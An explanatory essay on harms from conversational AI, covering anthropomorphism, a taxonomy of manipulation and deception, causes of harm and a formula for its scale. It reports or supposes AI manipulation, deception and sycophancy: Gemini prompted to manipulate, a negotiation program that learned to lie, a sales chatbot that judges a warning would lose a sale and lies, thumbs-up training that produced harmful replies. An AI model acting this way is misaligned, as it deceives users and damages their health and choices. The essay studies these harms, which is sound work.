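# Harms from AI Systems That Communicate Like People: Categories, Causes and Scale

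## The systems and the words used to describe their influence

Communicative AI systems are those that affect people mainly through conversation, in text or voice. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, customer-service chatbots, tutoring and health-advice tools, and companion apps such as Replika, which offer the user a friend or romantic partner. Some of the harm these systems do comes from misunderstanding what a chatbot is or knows, some from psychological effects that nobody planned, and some from people or companies who use a chatbot's persuasiveness to get something from the person talking to it. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how chatbots come to converse, and words for the ways one party can influence another.

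### How a chatbot comes to converse

Today's chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), statistical models with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train an LLM on a single task, predicting the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. They run it over an enormous body of writing, compare each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjust the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. To produce text, the software picks a likely next word, appends it and repeats. The training objective does not measure whether the text is true or good for the reader. A model improves at the task by matching what people write, which includes condolences and boasts as well as facts.

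AI systems learn human-like talk from their training text, without anyone programming it. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that this text is full of first-hand accounts of human states and experiences. It cites an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained remarks that would sound anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

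After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage is preference training. People compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, a second model often learns to imitate their judgements, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make highly rated answers more likely. This training rewards high ratings, which an answer can earn because it is right, because it is pleasant, or because it sounds confident and the rater could not check it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) names false confidence among the behaviours that this kind of training can induce. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a related behaviour. Developers also use training to discourage some behaviours. They train most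 general chatbots to deny being sentient, for example, though the chatbots do not always do so.

The third layer is the operator's instructions. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot or builds a product on it. It typically places a text called the system prompt before the conversation, where the user does not normally see it. The prompt can set a name, a tone, a list of forbidden topics or a goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro different prompts. One gave the model a covert goal, to bring the participant round to a particular view, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Another gave it a covert goal without asking for the tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained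 at least one manipulative tactic under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second. The second figure is perhaps more interesting, because an operator could write that prompt in good conscience.

These three layers are enough to explain why a chatbot sounds caring or certain. People write "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" to each other, raters tend to like it, and an operator may have requested it by asking for a warm tone. Training would produce this sentence whether or not the model felt anything, so it does little to settle the dispute among philosophers and AI researchers over whether a language model could have anything like feelings. Similarly, a chatbot can produce "this is perfectly safe" whether or not it has reliable information about safety.

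### Anthropomorphism, from ELIZA to current products

Even a simple program can prompt anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or understanding to a machine. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template and put the pieces into a stock reply. It could turn any sentence with "I am" followed by some words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. When a user typed that her boyfriend thought she was depressed, the program replied that it was sorry to hear it. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because when a therapist responds to a story about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking, rather than being ignorant of boats. In his account,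 users themselves supply the background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they attribute to their conversation partner.

Psychologists can partly explain why people respond to machines as if they were human, and Akbulut and colleagues summarise the explanation in *All Too Human?*. People understand unfamiliar things by drawing on what they know best, other people, and they do this largely involuntarily once a cue prompts it. The tendency is stronger when they want to explain behaviour or want company. For example, participants whom experimenters had reminded of their loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like. Knowing that something is a machine does little to prevent the response. In experiments from the 1990s, participants applied norms of politeness and gender stereotypes to computers that they knew to be computers. Later work qualifies this finding, since how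 socially people behave seems to depend on the cues a particular technology provides. Still, a label reading "you are talking to an AI" may correct a user's belief without changing much of the user's response.

Many of the cues come from language. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the wording in 395 exchanges from 50 published sources into 19 types. One type is the expression of vulnerability, as when Microsoft's Bing Chat produced "Please don't judge me"; a Replika companion produced "You can't ignore me forever!" The paper uses exchanges that someone had already described as human-like or harmful, so they show the range of such wording but not how common it is.

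ELIZA could do little more than rearrange the user's last sentence and occasionally bring back an earlier one. Current products add four things.

- **Voice.** Studies of digital assistants, which *All Too Human?* reviews, found that a realistic voice produced more emotional trust and a stronger sense of social presence than a synthetic one.
- **Memory.** Many products keep facts about the user and bring them up later, which makes an answer more relevant and also gives it more to work with if the aim is to persuade.
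- **Length.** A conversation can run for hours or resume over months. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that persuasion can then proceed in steps too small to notice, with each step adjusted to the user's last reply, and that no human reviews more than a sliver of the resulting text.
- **Tools.** A chatbot with access to other software can search the web, send messages or place an order, so that advice and action happen in the same exchange.

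The evidence on influence does not yet cover everything on this list. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which announced Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments, lists audio, video, images and the ability to act as topics for the laboratory's next round of research.

### One recommendation, several kinds of influence

In the health part of those experiments, participants chose between two fictitious food supplements. For those who picked sleep as their topic, one supplement brought on sleep quickly and consistently but raised the risk of grogginess the next morning, while the other acted slowly and carried less risk. Suppose a shop's chatbot always recommends the fast one. It could do so in any of the following ways.

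| Wording | Kind of influence | What makes it so |
|---|---|---|
| "The fast one works sooner, but it makes grogginess more likely. If your mornings are free, that may not bother you." | Rational persuasion | The user gets relevant facts, including the drawback, and can weigh them. |
| "One more night like that and you could lose your job. Order in the next ten minutes." (The deadline is fictitious.) | Manipulation | Fear and false urgency crowd out the weighing. |
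| "Trials found no side effects at all." (There were no trials.) | Deception, a special case of manipulation | The user acquires a false belief, and the aim is a sale. |
| "Order it, or your employer hears what you told me about your drinking." | Coercion | A threat removes any acceptable alternative. |
| "It costs £90." (The usual price is £9, and the user is housebound with no other supplier.) | Exploitation | The seller takes unfair advantage of the user's circumstances. |

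The terms follow El-Sayed and colleagues. Influence is the widest of them, and it comes as persuasion, coercion or exploitation. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It divides into rational persuasion and manipulation, with many mixed cases. Coercion works openly, through threats or force, where manipulation usually works under cover. Exploitation does not have to leave the victim worse off; the wrong lies in using someone's position for one's own gain. The last row of the table also shows that exploitation may be invisible in a transcript. Every word of that message is true, and only the user's situation makes it objectionable. (Deliberate exploitation, in the sense of using communicative ability to gain something at the expense of the person addressed, is a broader idea. It can proceed by manipulation, deception or threats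 as well.)

For the two kinds of persuasion El-Sayed and colleagues give definitions that apply to a system's output. Output is rationally persuasive if it

1. is likely to lead the people who receive it to form, strengthen or alter a belief, a preference or a way of behaving, and
2. does so by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

Output is manipulative if it meets the same first condition and works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

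The second definition does not mention intention. In the philosophical accounts behind it, manipulation is something a person does on purpose, but El-Sayed and colleagues ask only what the output is likely to do. This avoids the question of whether a language model can intend anything, which seems wise, but on a strict reading it also makes some ordinary errors manipulative. A chatbot that reports "no side effects" because its training text was wrong has misrepresented information in a way likely to spoil a decision. Their definition of deception, taken from earlier work on AI deception, avoids this problem because it requires that false beliefs be produced in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. In the 2026 experiments, Akbulut and colleagues put the word "deliberately" back into their account of manipulation. This excludes honest errors but brings back the question of whether the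 deliberation that counts is the model's or that of whoever wrote its instructions.

El-Sayed and colleagues raise a second difficulty themselves, which is that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The supplement chatbot could do the equivalent by describing both products accurately and then remarking on how tired the user must look to colleagues. Appealing to emotion is not always manipulative, since they accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotional information into account. If a supplement interacts dangerously with a user's medicine, a frightening warning is appropriate. They also hold that sound arguments drift towards manipulation when they use technical language the listener cannot follow. Anyone judging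 a conversation therefore has to know what is true, what is relevant and what this particular listener can understand, and a transcript often shows only part of that.

They left exploitation and physical coercion out of their paper. In 2024 they wrote that exploitative and coercive capabilities in AI systems "remain largely hypothetical", whereas others had already documented persuasive capabilities. Later evidence on fraud and on systems that act on their own is relevant to that judgement.

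### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Manipulation can wrong a person even when it does no damage. El-Sayed and colleagues use the term "process harm" for influence that bypasses or overrides the person's own reasoning. On many philosophical accounts, such influence is wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does.

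Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A user whom the chatbot has frightened into buying the fast supplement may sleep well, but has still suffered process harm. Another user may hear an accurate and balanced case for the supplement, sensibly decide to take it, and fall ill from a previously unknown allergy. This user has suffered outcome harm but no process harm, because rational persuasion carries none under this scheme.

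It matters in practice whether a rule targets a system's tactics or their outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues read it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where the outcome is, or is likely to be, significant harm. But outcomes are hard to foresee. Advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can examine a model's tactics before release, so it would be useful if those tactics predicted harm.

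The 2026 experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Each participant rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read a set of cards, and then rated their view again. The cards were slanted too, so the studies compared a one-sided chatbot with one-sided reading. As a proxy for process harm, the researchers had another language model count eight manipulative tactics in the public-policy conversations only, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measured changes in belief and willingness to act, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment for a trial of the supplement.

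On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did. Telling the model to manipulate produced more than three times the rate of manipulative tactics as only giving it a goal, but the results of the two prompts did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the intended direction, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the causation could be reversed. For example, the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

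With the supplements, the openly manipulative prompt made participants more likely to switch sides than the cards or the milder prompt did. The milder prompt was worse than the cards at strengthening participants' existing preferences, and neither prompt produced a significant difference in what people were willing to do. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution on health made it stiff and repetitive, and that the cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. Participants' ratings of the model fit the first explanation.

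Both proxies are imprecise. The belief measure counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation, and the supplement is fictional, so it cannot harm anyone. But the experiments do give reason not to infer one kind of harm from the other, because a model that rarely uses the listed tactics may still influence people a good deal, perhaps no less than one that uses them constantly.

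## How the harms are sorted by cause and intent

The distinction between process harm and outcome harm describes what happened to a person but not who caused it. Knowing who caused it matters to anyone who wants compensation or wants to prevent the same harm from happening again. Researchers have published many lists of AI harms, but most only partly cover who was responsible. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 such lists into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They found people using one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training text or to freedom from government surveillance.

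### What the existing schemes sort on

Harms can be sorted by the kind of damage done. El-Sayed and colleagues list eight kinds of harm that persuasion by AI can lead to: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. Sociocultural harm is damage to social ties and cohesion, such as radicalisation. Autonomy harm is a loss of the ability to make informed choices, for example in someone who has left so many decisions to a chatbot that their own judgement has weakened. A list like this helps people notice harms they might otherwise miss, such as a chatbot persuading a farmer to use an unsafe pesticide.

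But grouping harms by type also puts very different events together. One example of economic harm is a mental-health chatbot that persuades an anxious user to spend less time in public places, and the user eventually quits their job. Another is a criminal who uses a model to run personalised scams that cost people their pensions. Victims in both cases lose their income, but better clinical guidance for the chatbot would not prevent the scams.

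*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of treating AI systems as human-like and sorts 21 concerns by the part of life they mainly affect. The five categories are epistemic (belief and trust), affective (attachment and misplaced empathy), human agency (control over one's own decisions and skills), normative (responsibility and moral status), and societal and institutional. This separates crediting a chatbot with knowledge from crediting it with feelings, and there is some evidence that the two are linked to different behaviour. In a preregistered study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, which the review describes, people who attributed more knowledge and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it took slightly less advice. The study does not establish that the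 attributions caused the difference.

On the other hand, the five heads scatter influence for profit. Freire and colleagues discuss companion apps that try to stop users from leaving under affective risks, and commercial manipulation more generally under societal ones. They say themselves that the heads overlap. None of the heads records whether anybody meant the effect to happen. (Some researchers sort by the chatbot's role instead; an analysis of 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations, which the review also covers, distinguishes a chatbot that starts something harmful from one that goes along with it.)

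Cause comes in, though unevenly, with Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They describe 21 risks in six areas, and three of the areas bear most directly on conversation:

- Misinformation harms come from false or misleading output, such as a wrong dose of a medicine.
- Malicious uses come from people who set out to cause harm, for instance with personalised scams.
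- Human-computer interaction harms come from users who trust the system too much or treat it as human.

One exchange can meet all three definitions, because misinformation depends on whether the output is true, malicious use on a person's aim, and anthropomorphism on the user's attitude. In an example of anthropomorphism from Weidinger and colleagues, an anxious user asks for help and the system claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. The claim is false, so it is also misinformation. If a company had put the claim in the system prompt to attract customers, that would at least come close to malicious use.

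The 2021 scheme by Weidinger and colleagues has no separate category for deception that originates in the system. Its human-computer interaction area includes a 2017 experiment in which two programs negotiated with each other in ordinary language. The researchers reported that the programs learned to deceive without anyone designing them to, a finding that has little to do with how users see the machine. Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that any output that causes a false belief may be best understood as deception, a broad definition that would include unintentional errors.

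Slattery and colleagues sort most directly by cause. They code each risk by source (a human or an AI system), intent and timing (before or after deployment). A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Each code also has an "Other" option for risks that don't fit. They could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, and for 21% of those the source was either ambiguous or an interaction between people and AI. Many harms from conversation probably belong in that 21% because both sides contribute to them, as when a user and a chatbot talk each other into a false belief.

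The codes also group together some importantly different cases. "Human, intentional, after deployment" covers both a shop that instructs its chatbot to mislead customers and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to impersonate someone's daughter. The timing code adds little, because conversations cause harm after deployment even when the fault comes from training.

### Five causes, and one injury that fits them all

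For harms from conversation, five categories of cause seem to be enough.

| Category | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The chatbot gets the facts or the request wrong, or the user is wrong about what the chatbot can do. | A chatbot puts a sudden headache and double vision down to a hangover, when the user needs an ambulance. |
| Unintended psychological effect | The conversation changes what the user believes or feels in a way that nobody planned. The result may be a false belief or emotional dependence. | A user puts the supposed needs of a companion chatbot before their own. |
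| Influence that serves the operator | The company that runs the chatbot gains by steering the user. | A companion app meets a goodbye with a manipulative message, to prolong the chat. |
| Use by people against others | Someone uses the system to deceive or pressure another person. | A fraudster has a model write as a relative of the victim to obtain bank details. |
| Deception by a system completing a task | The system misleads someone because doing so helps with its task, and nobody asked it to. | A negotiating program learns to deceive the other side. |

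Weidinger and colleagues give the examples of the headache, the bank details and the negotiator, and Freire and colleagues describe the two companions. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues classed false information as an observed risk, but fraud, overreliance and the exploitation of users' trust as anticipated risks. By 2026 Freire and colleagues could cite experiments on overreliance and an audit of manipulative companion apps.

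The same injury can fall into any of the five categories. Suppose a man who takes heart medicine asks a chatbot whether he can safely add a certain sleep supplement. The chatbot says yes, he takes both, and the combination puts him in hospital. In the examples that follow, only the reason for the chatbot's reply changes.

It may have been a misunderstanding. Perhaps the model's training text was older than the warning about this combination, or the man gave a brand name that refers to a different drug in another country. In that case, the developer is responsible for whatever it claimed about the model's reliability, and the operator is responsible if it offered health advice without checking the answers. Up-to-date drug data would help, as would having the chatbot ask which drug the man means. Improving the model's general accuracy is less certain to help. Weidinger and colleagues argue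 that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it and are unprepared for its errors.

Or suppose the man had been discussing his insomnia with the chatbot for months. It warned him about the combination at first, but he objected each time, and the model eventually agreed with him because its preference training had rewarded agreeable answers. By then he trusted it more than his pharmacist. This is an unintended psychological effect. Better drug data would not have helped, because the model had already given the correct warning several times. The developer is responsible for choosing what to reward, even though it did not want this result. To prevent a repeat, it would have to change the training and test the model in long conversations with users who push back.

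In another version, the operator sells the supplement and uses the system prompt to tell the chatbot to reassure anyone who asks about safety. The model is following its instructions, so responsibility lies mainly with the operator. The remedies are largely legal, such as liability for the injury or a regulator's right to inspect system prompts. Retraining the model would help only if it then refused such instructions.

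A fraudster with counterfeit capsules to sell might set up a chatbot that poses as a pharmacist. The fraudster and the supplement company both want money, and Weidinger and colleagues put product developers with harmful aims in the same area as malicious users. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because the company has an address and a reputation, and a court can order it to rewrite its prompt, whereas the police have to find the fraudster first. Until they do, prevention depends on others, including the developer that can detect misuse of its model, the firm that processes the payments, and the man himself, if he has some way of checking that a pharmacist is real.

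Finally, the chatbot may belong to an honest shop. The shop has told it to increase the share of customers who complete an order and not to make false claims about safety. The model writes in its working notes that a warning would probably lose the sale, then tells the man that the supplement is safe. No person intended the lie, but the shop and the developer are still responsible for what they deployed and how well they tested it. They could give the model a different goal, test whether it deceives people under this kind of pressure, and have a human approve its health claims. Giving it more facts would not help, because it already had the relevant fact.

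Weidinger and colleagues make a similar argument about privacy. A model can reveal something private because it memorised the fact from its training text or because it correctly inferred it from other information. The person exposed may see no difference, but cleaning the training text prevents only the first kind of disclosure. They also caution that knowing where a risk comes from doesn't always show how to fix it, and the supplement case supports this. A separate program that checked every recommendation against a list of drug interactions could have protected the man from the error, from the chatbot that gave way and from the one that was trying to make a sale, but not from the fraudster, who would never install it, and perhaps not from the supplement company.

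Real cases can also have several causes. For example, a company may profit from long conversations while its model flatters users for reasons nobody at the company chose. More than one party is then responsible, and more than one thing needs fixing.

### Whether a system can intend anything

Deception requires an aim other than the truth, so if language models cannot have aims, they cannot deceive. The category of deception by a system would then be empty, and what the honest shop's chatbot did would count only as a malfunction.

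*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that may manipulate people without their designers intending it. It describes possible notions of manipulation along four dimensions (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). A system has an incentive to influence a person if a change in that person's behaviour would improve its results on the measure it works towards. A recommender system, which chooses what to show people on a website, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Intent is defined by what a system does, leaving aside what it is like inside. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is how far the influence escapes the person's notice, and harm is the damage done. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023)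 explains how these dimensions apply to the European Union's rules, which concern "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

It seems best to treat covertness as evidence of manipulation that is sometimes absent, although many definitions require it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user cannot see. This definition covers the supplement company with its secret instructions, but not a chatbot that announces its sales target and then shames the customer into buying. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation that need not be hidden, and Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* also regards covertness as too strict a requirement.

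The main argument for a functional notion of intent is that it helps predict what a system will do next. A chatbot that makes a false statement because it lacks a fact should stop once it has the fact. If the statement was part of a plan to make a sale, the chatbot may switch to another false statement when the first is blocked. Predicting behaviour this way does not require a view on whether the chatbot is conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Freire and colleagues discuss, called this approach the intentional stance. For example, it is usually easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code.

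The 2017 negotiation experiment is a fairly clear example. Weidinger and colleagues report that the researchers had the model plan ahead by simulating complete continuations of the conversation, a technique that could find messages that would draw a particular response from the other side. This meets the functional definition almost word for word. Such a program would be awkward to describe without a word like "aim", and using the word does not imply that the program felt anything.

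Freire and colleagues are not convinced that this amounts to real intention. They point out that Dennett's stance is a strategy for explaining behaviour and implies nothing about the nature of the thing explained. If intent is defined by how an observer can understand a system, it may be attributed to any system that is convenient to describe that way, including a chess program. On a stricter account, Carlos Montemayor denied that the language model GPT-3 had communicative intentions, because it had no communicative goals or motives and could not take part in an activity with a shared purpose. Attah has since replied that language models may have such intentions in a weak sense, because they select from a system of possible choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide choice of outputs is enough.

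Planning is also hard to identify in practice. The best available evidence is often the text a model produces before its answer, but Freire and colleagues warn that this text may not accurately describe the computation behind the answer. The honest shop's chatbot might have written that a warning would lose the sale without that sentence affecting its reply. It might also have given the same reply because a warning would lose the sale, but never written that reason down.

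Critics also worry that people who see intent and identity in a machine will shift responsibility to it from its developers, as Weidinger and colleagues expected. An experiment by Petersen and Almor, cited by Freire and colleagues, has since given this some support. It found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators. A company could clearly benefit if the public held its AI system responsible for the company's decisions.

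Intent is used both to work out what to repair and to assign blame, so the two sides are less opposed than they look. Engineers can use the functional notion of intent for repairs, provided they test it by changing the system's goal and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. That notion is a poor basis for blame, since a chatbot can't pay compensation or be deterred by a fine. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people remain the source of its objectives and limits. On this view, one can say that the chatbot deceived the man and still require the shop to compensate him.

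A harder case is a system trained for engagement or approval by people who meant no harm. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) and his colleagues took a model that had already been through safety training and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward was a thumbs-up from the user. The model got better at earning approval, but in rare cases it also behaved harmfully. Carroll's example is a user called Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the system's memory. A company could run much the same training just to please its customers.

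The incentive in such a case is clear, because a user with an addiction may give a thumbs-up to the wrong reply and not to the right one. Intent is much less clear, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a reply that happened to earn approval without the model planning anything. Even the functional definition of intent may not be enough to settle the question. The developers wanted users' approval, and the harm was a side effect of pursuing it.

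*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a way to assign responsibility without settling what the model intended. Intention can be imputed to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the system's foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does. In the thumbs-up case, the designers' aims and the product's purpose reveal little, because everyone wanted a chatbot that people liked. Foreseeability is more useful, though what is foreseeable changes over time. The first developer to see this behaviour could reasonably call it a surprise, but a developer who trains on users' approval today without checking what the model tells vulnerable people has less of an excuse.

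A harm can therefore also change category while the software stays the same. At first, the effect on someone like Pedro is unintended psychological harm. If the company later finds the pattern in its data and does nothing because usage is rising, the effect becomes influence that serves the operator. The damage in each conversation may be too slight for anyone to complain about. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of people who stay on a platform longer than they want to, leaving some laundry undone on any one evening but losing perhaps years of their lives in total. A transcript of one conversation will rarely show which category applies. The company's records of what it measured, when it learned of the effect and what it did then are better evidence.

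## How communicative ability changes the size of a harm

Whether a more capable chatbot would make a harm larger depends partly on which of its skills has improved. Communicative ability includes at least seven things: fluency, speed and volume, inferring traits, expressed empathy, persona and voice, memory, and argument. A program can have some of these without the others. ELIZA could seem sympathetic without being able to argue for anything, and a program can write flawless sentences without remembering them.

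### How the abilities compare with people's

In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) make the broadest claim about these skills. Drawing on other researchers' studies, they conclude that recent LLMs excel at writing persuasively and empathetically, inferring a user's traits from text and passing for human in conversation, in many cases better than people do. They add that the models do this without any true empathy or social understanding. They expect warnings against anthropomorphism to lose force now that the systems behave in human-like ways.

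The evidence is a little thinner than that summary suggests. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an article for general readers, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) call the paper a meta-analysis, which normally means pooling the numbers from earlier studies. The journal abstract calls it a perspective, which is closer to an argued essay. The models they name, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also old. Current models can probably do at least what these results show, but they may not do it by default, since developers have changed what they train for.

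In a Turing test, a well-known test of fluency, a judge chats by text and then says whether the other party was a person. Peter and colleagues report that current chatbots pass reliably. Passing shows that the judge noticed nothing odd, but not that the chatbot understood the judge. A wrong answer also looks much like a right one when both are fluent.

AI systems can hold conversations faster and in greater numbers than people can, which hardly needs an experiment to show. Suppose a service holds 100 million conversations a day and a person would need fifteen minutes for each. One person could manage 32 in an eight-hour shift, so matching the service would take more than three million people.

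Peter and colleagues support their point about inferring traits with a study in which LLMs excelled at judging subtle sentiment in people's messages, and their point about empathy with experiments in which GPT-4 outperformed people at writing empathetically. Both results are about text. A message can read as kind and still be bad for the person who gets it, for example if it agrees with them that a worried friend is an enemy.

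Much of the evidence on persona and voice does not compare machines with people. Peter and colleagues describe LLMs as masters of role-play that can imitate a wide range of characters, and the voice studies that Akbulut and colleagues reviewed compared realistic voices with synthetic ones. Memory is also hard to compare, because a product that stores a remark can repeat it exactly a year later, which few friends could do, but it can draw only on what it stored.

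The persuasiveness of AI and human arguments is easier to compare, because an experimenter can show some people an argument written by a machine and others one written by a person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025), the University of Sydney's announcement of the paper by Peter and colleagues, mentions a controversial, secret study on the forum Reddit that reported AI bots to be up to six times as persuasive as human users. That figure may be so high partly because the bots were compared with ordinary forum users rather than professional campaigners.

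None of this measures harm. A chatbot that argues badly could do more damage than one that argues as well as a barrister if it talks to many more people.

### An accounting formula

One way to keep track is to write the expected harm over some period as a product of five terms:

*H = N × c × p × q × L*

- *N* is the number of people reached.
- *c* is the number of conversations per person.
- *p* is the share of conversations in which the harmful pattern occurs.
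- *q* is the chance that the pattern changes what the person believes or does.
- *L* is the loss when it does.

For illustration, a shop's chatbot might talk to a million people fifty times each in a year. If it gives bad advice in 0.1% of those 50 million conversations, it does so 50,000 times. If people act on 2% of that advice, they make 1,000 mistakes, and at £500 each the total loss is £500,000.

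*q* should include only the extra chance due to the chatbot, because some people would have made the same mistake anyway. Persuasion experiments mostly estimate this term, by comparing people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. *L* should include losses to people who never used the chatbot, such as a partner whom the user leaves on its advice. The formula leaves process harm out of *L*, but where the harmful pattern is manipulation, *N × c × p* is a rough count of it.

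Each ability moves particular terms, and most can move them in both directions. The table is mostly reasoning rather than measurement.

| Ability | What it tends to raise | What it can lower |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | *q*, because errors sound like knowledge | *p*, because the chatbot misreads fewer requests |
| Speed and volume | *N* and *c* | *L*, when a warning reaches someone at three in the morning |
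| Inferring traits | *q*, through tailored appeals | *p*, when the chatbot recognises distress and changes course |
| Expressed empathy | *c* and *q*, because people return and trust it | *L*, when people disclose a crisis early enough to get help |
| Persona and voice | *c* and *q* | *p*, when a tutor persona asks questions instead of supplying answers |
| Memory | *c* and *q* | *p*, when the chatbot connects warning signs from different days |
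| Argument | *q*, for false claims as well as true ones | *q* for other falsehoods, when it talks someone out of a belief |

Because the terms multiply, safer answers do not guarantee less harm. Suppose an upgrade halves the shop chatbot's rate of bad advice, but customers like the new version, use it 50% more often and become twice as likely to follow its recommendations. The loss is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5 times what it was, or £750,000. This arithmetic underlies Weidinger and colleagues' argument that a more accurate model may be more dangerous. The argument holds only if reliance grows by a larger factor than errors shrink. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between drug advice and film recommendations.

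Memory is perhaps the clearest real example of an ability that can both reduce and increase harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tested what it calls safety summaries as part of an effort to recognise risks of self-harm or violence that only become clear over time. A chatbot without memory cannot connect a remark on Monday with another on Thursday. But memory also lets a chatbot that is selling something return to the argument that nearly worked last time, and it gives a lonely user another reason to come back.

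Developers can also reduce *p* directly, and there are signs that they have. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The failure rate therefore fell from 14% to about 1%, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about an eighth over the past year. If the simulations resembled real use, the fall in *p* would easily outweigh the rise in *N*. However, the tests are OpenAI's own and cover only self-harm.

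### Why averages mislead

Multiplying the average of each term gives the right total only if the terms are uncorrelated across people. For harms from conversation, they are probably correlated. An isolated person, for example, may talk to a chatbot for hours and also have nobody to check its claims with.

In this illustrative example, exposure is the number of conversations a user has, and susceptibility is the chance that a harmful pattern affects them. Both are scaled so that an ordinary user scores 1, and 1% of users score 10 on both.

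- Average exposure is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, and average susceptibility is the same.
- Multiplying the averages gives 1.09 × 1.09 = 1.19.
- The true mean multiplies the terms within each person first, which gives 0.99 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1.99.

The calculation from averages therefore leaves out 40% of the harm. The missing 0.80 is the covariance of exposure and susceptibility, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The 1% also account for half of the harm (1.00 out of 1.99).

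A safeguard that halved the susceptibility of the 1% and did nothing for anyone else would cut the true total harm by a quarter, from 1.99 to 1.49. A calculation from averages would put the reduction at less than 5%. Experiments can also miss this effect, since more than a third of random samples of 100 users would include nobody from the group that suffers half the harm.

Better communicative ability could concentrate the harm further. Empathy and memory presumably increase use most among people who have few others to listen to them, and these people may also be the least able to discount what the system tells them.

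### How often the harmful patterns occur

The best public estimates come from AI companies, because they have the conversation records. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the share of users who show signs of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also cites this figure.

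| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
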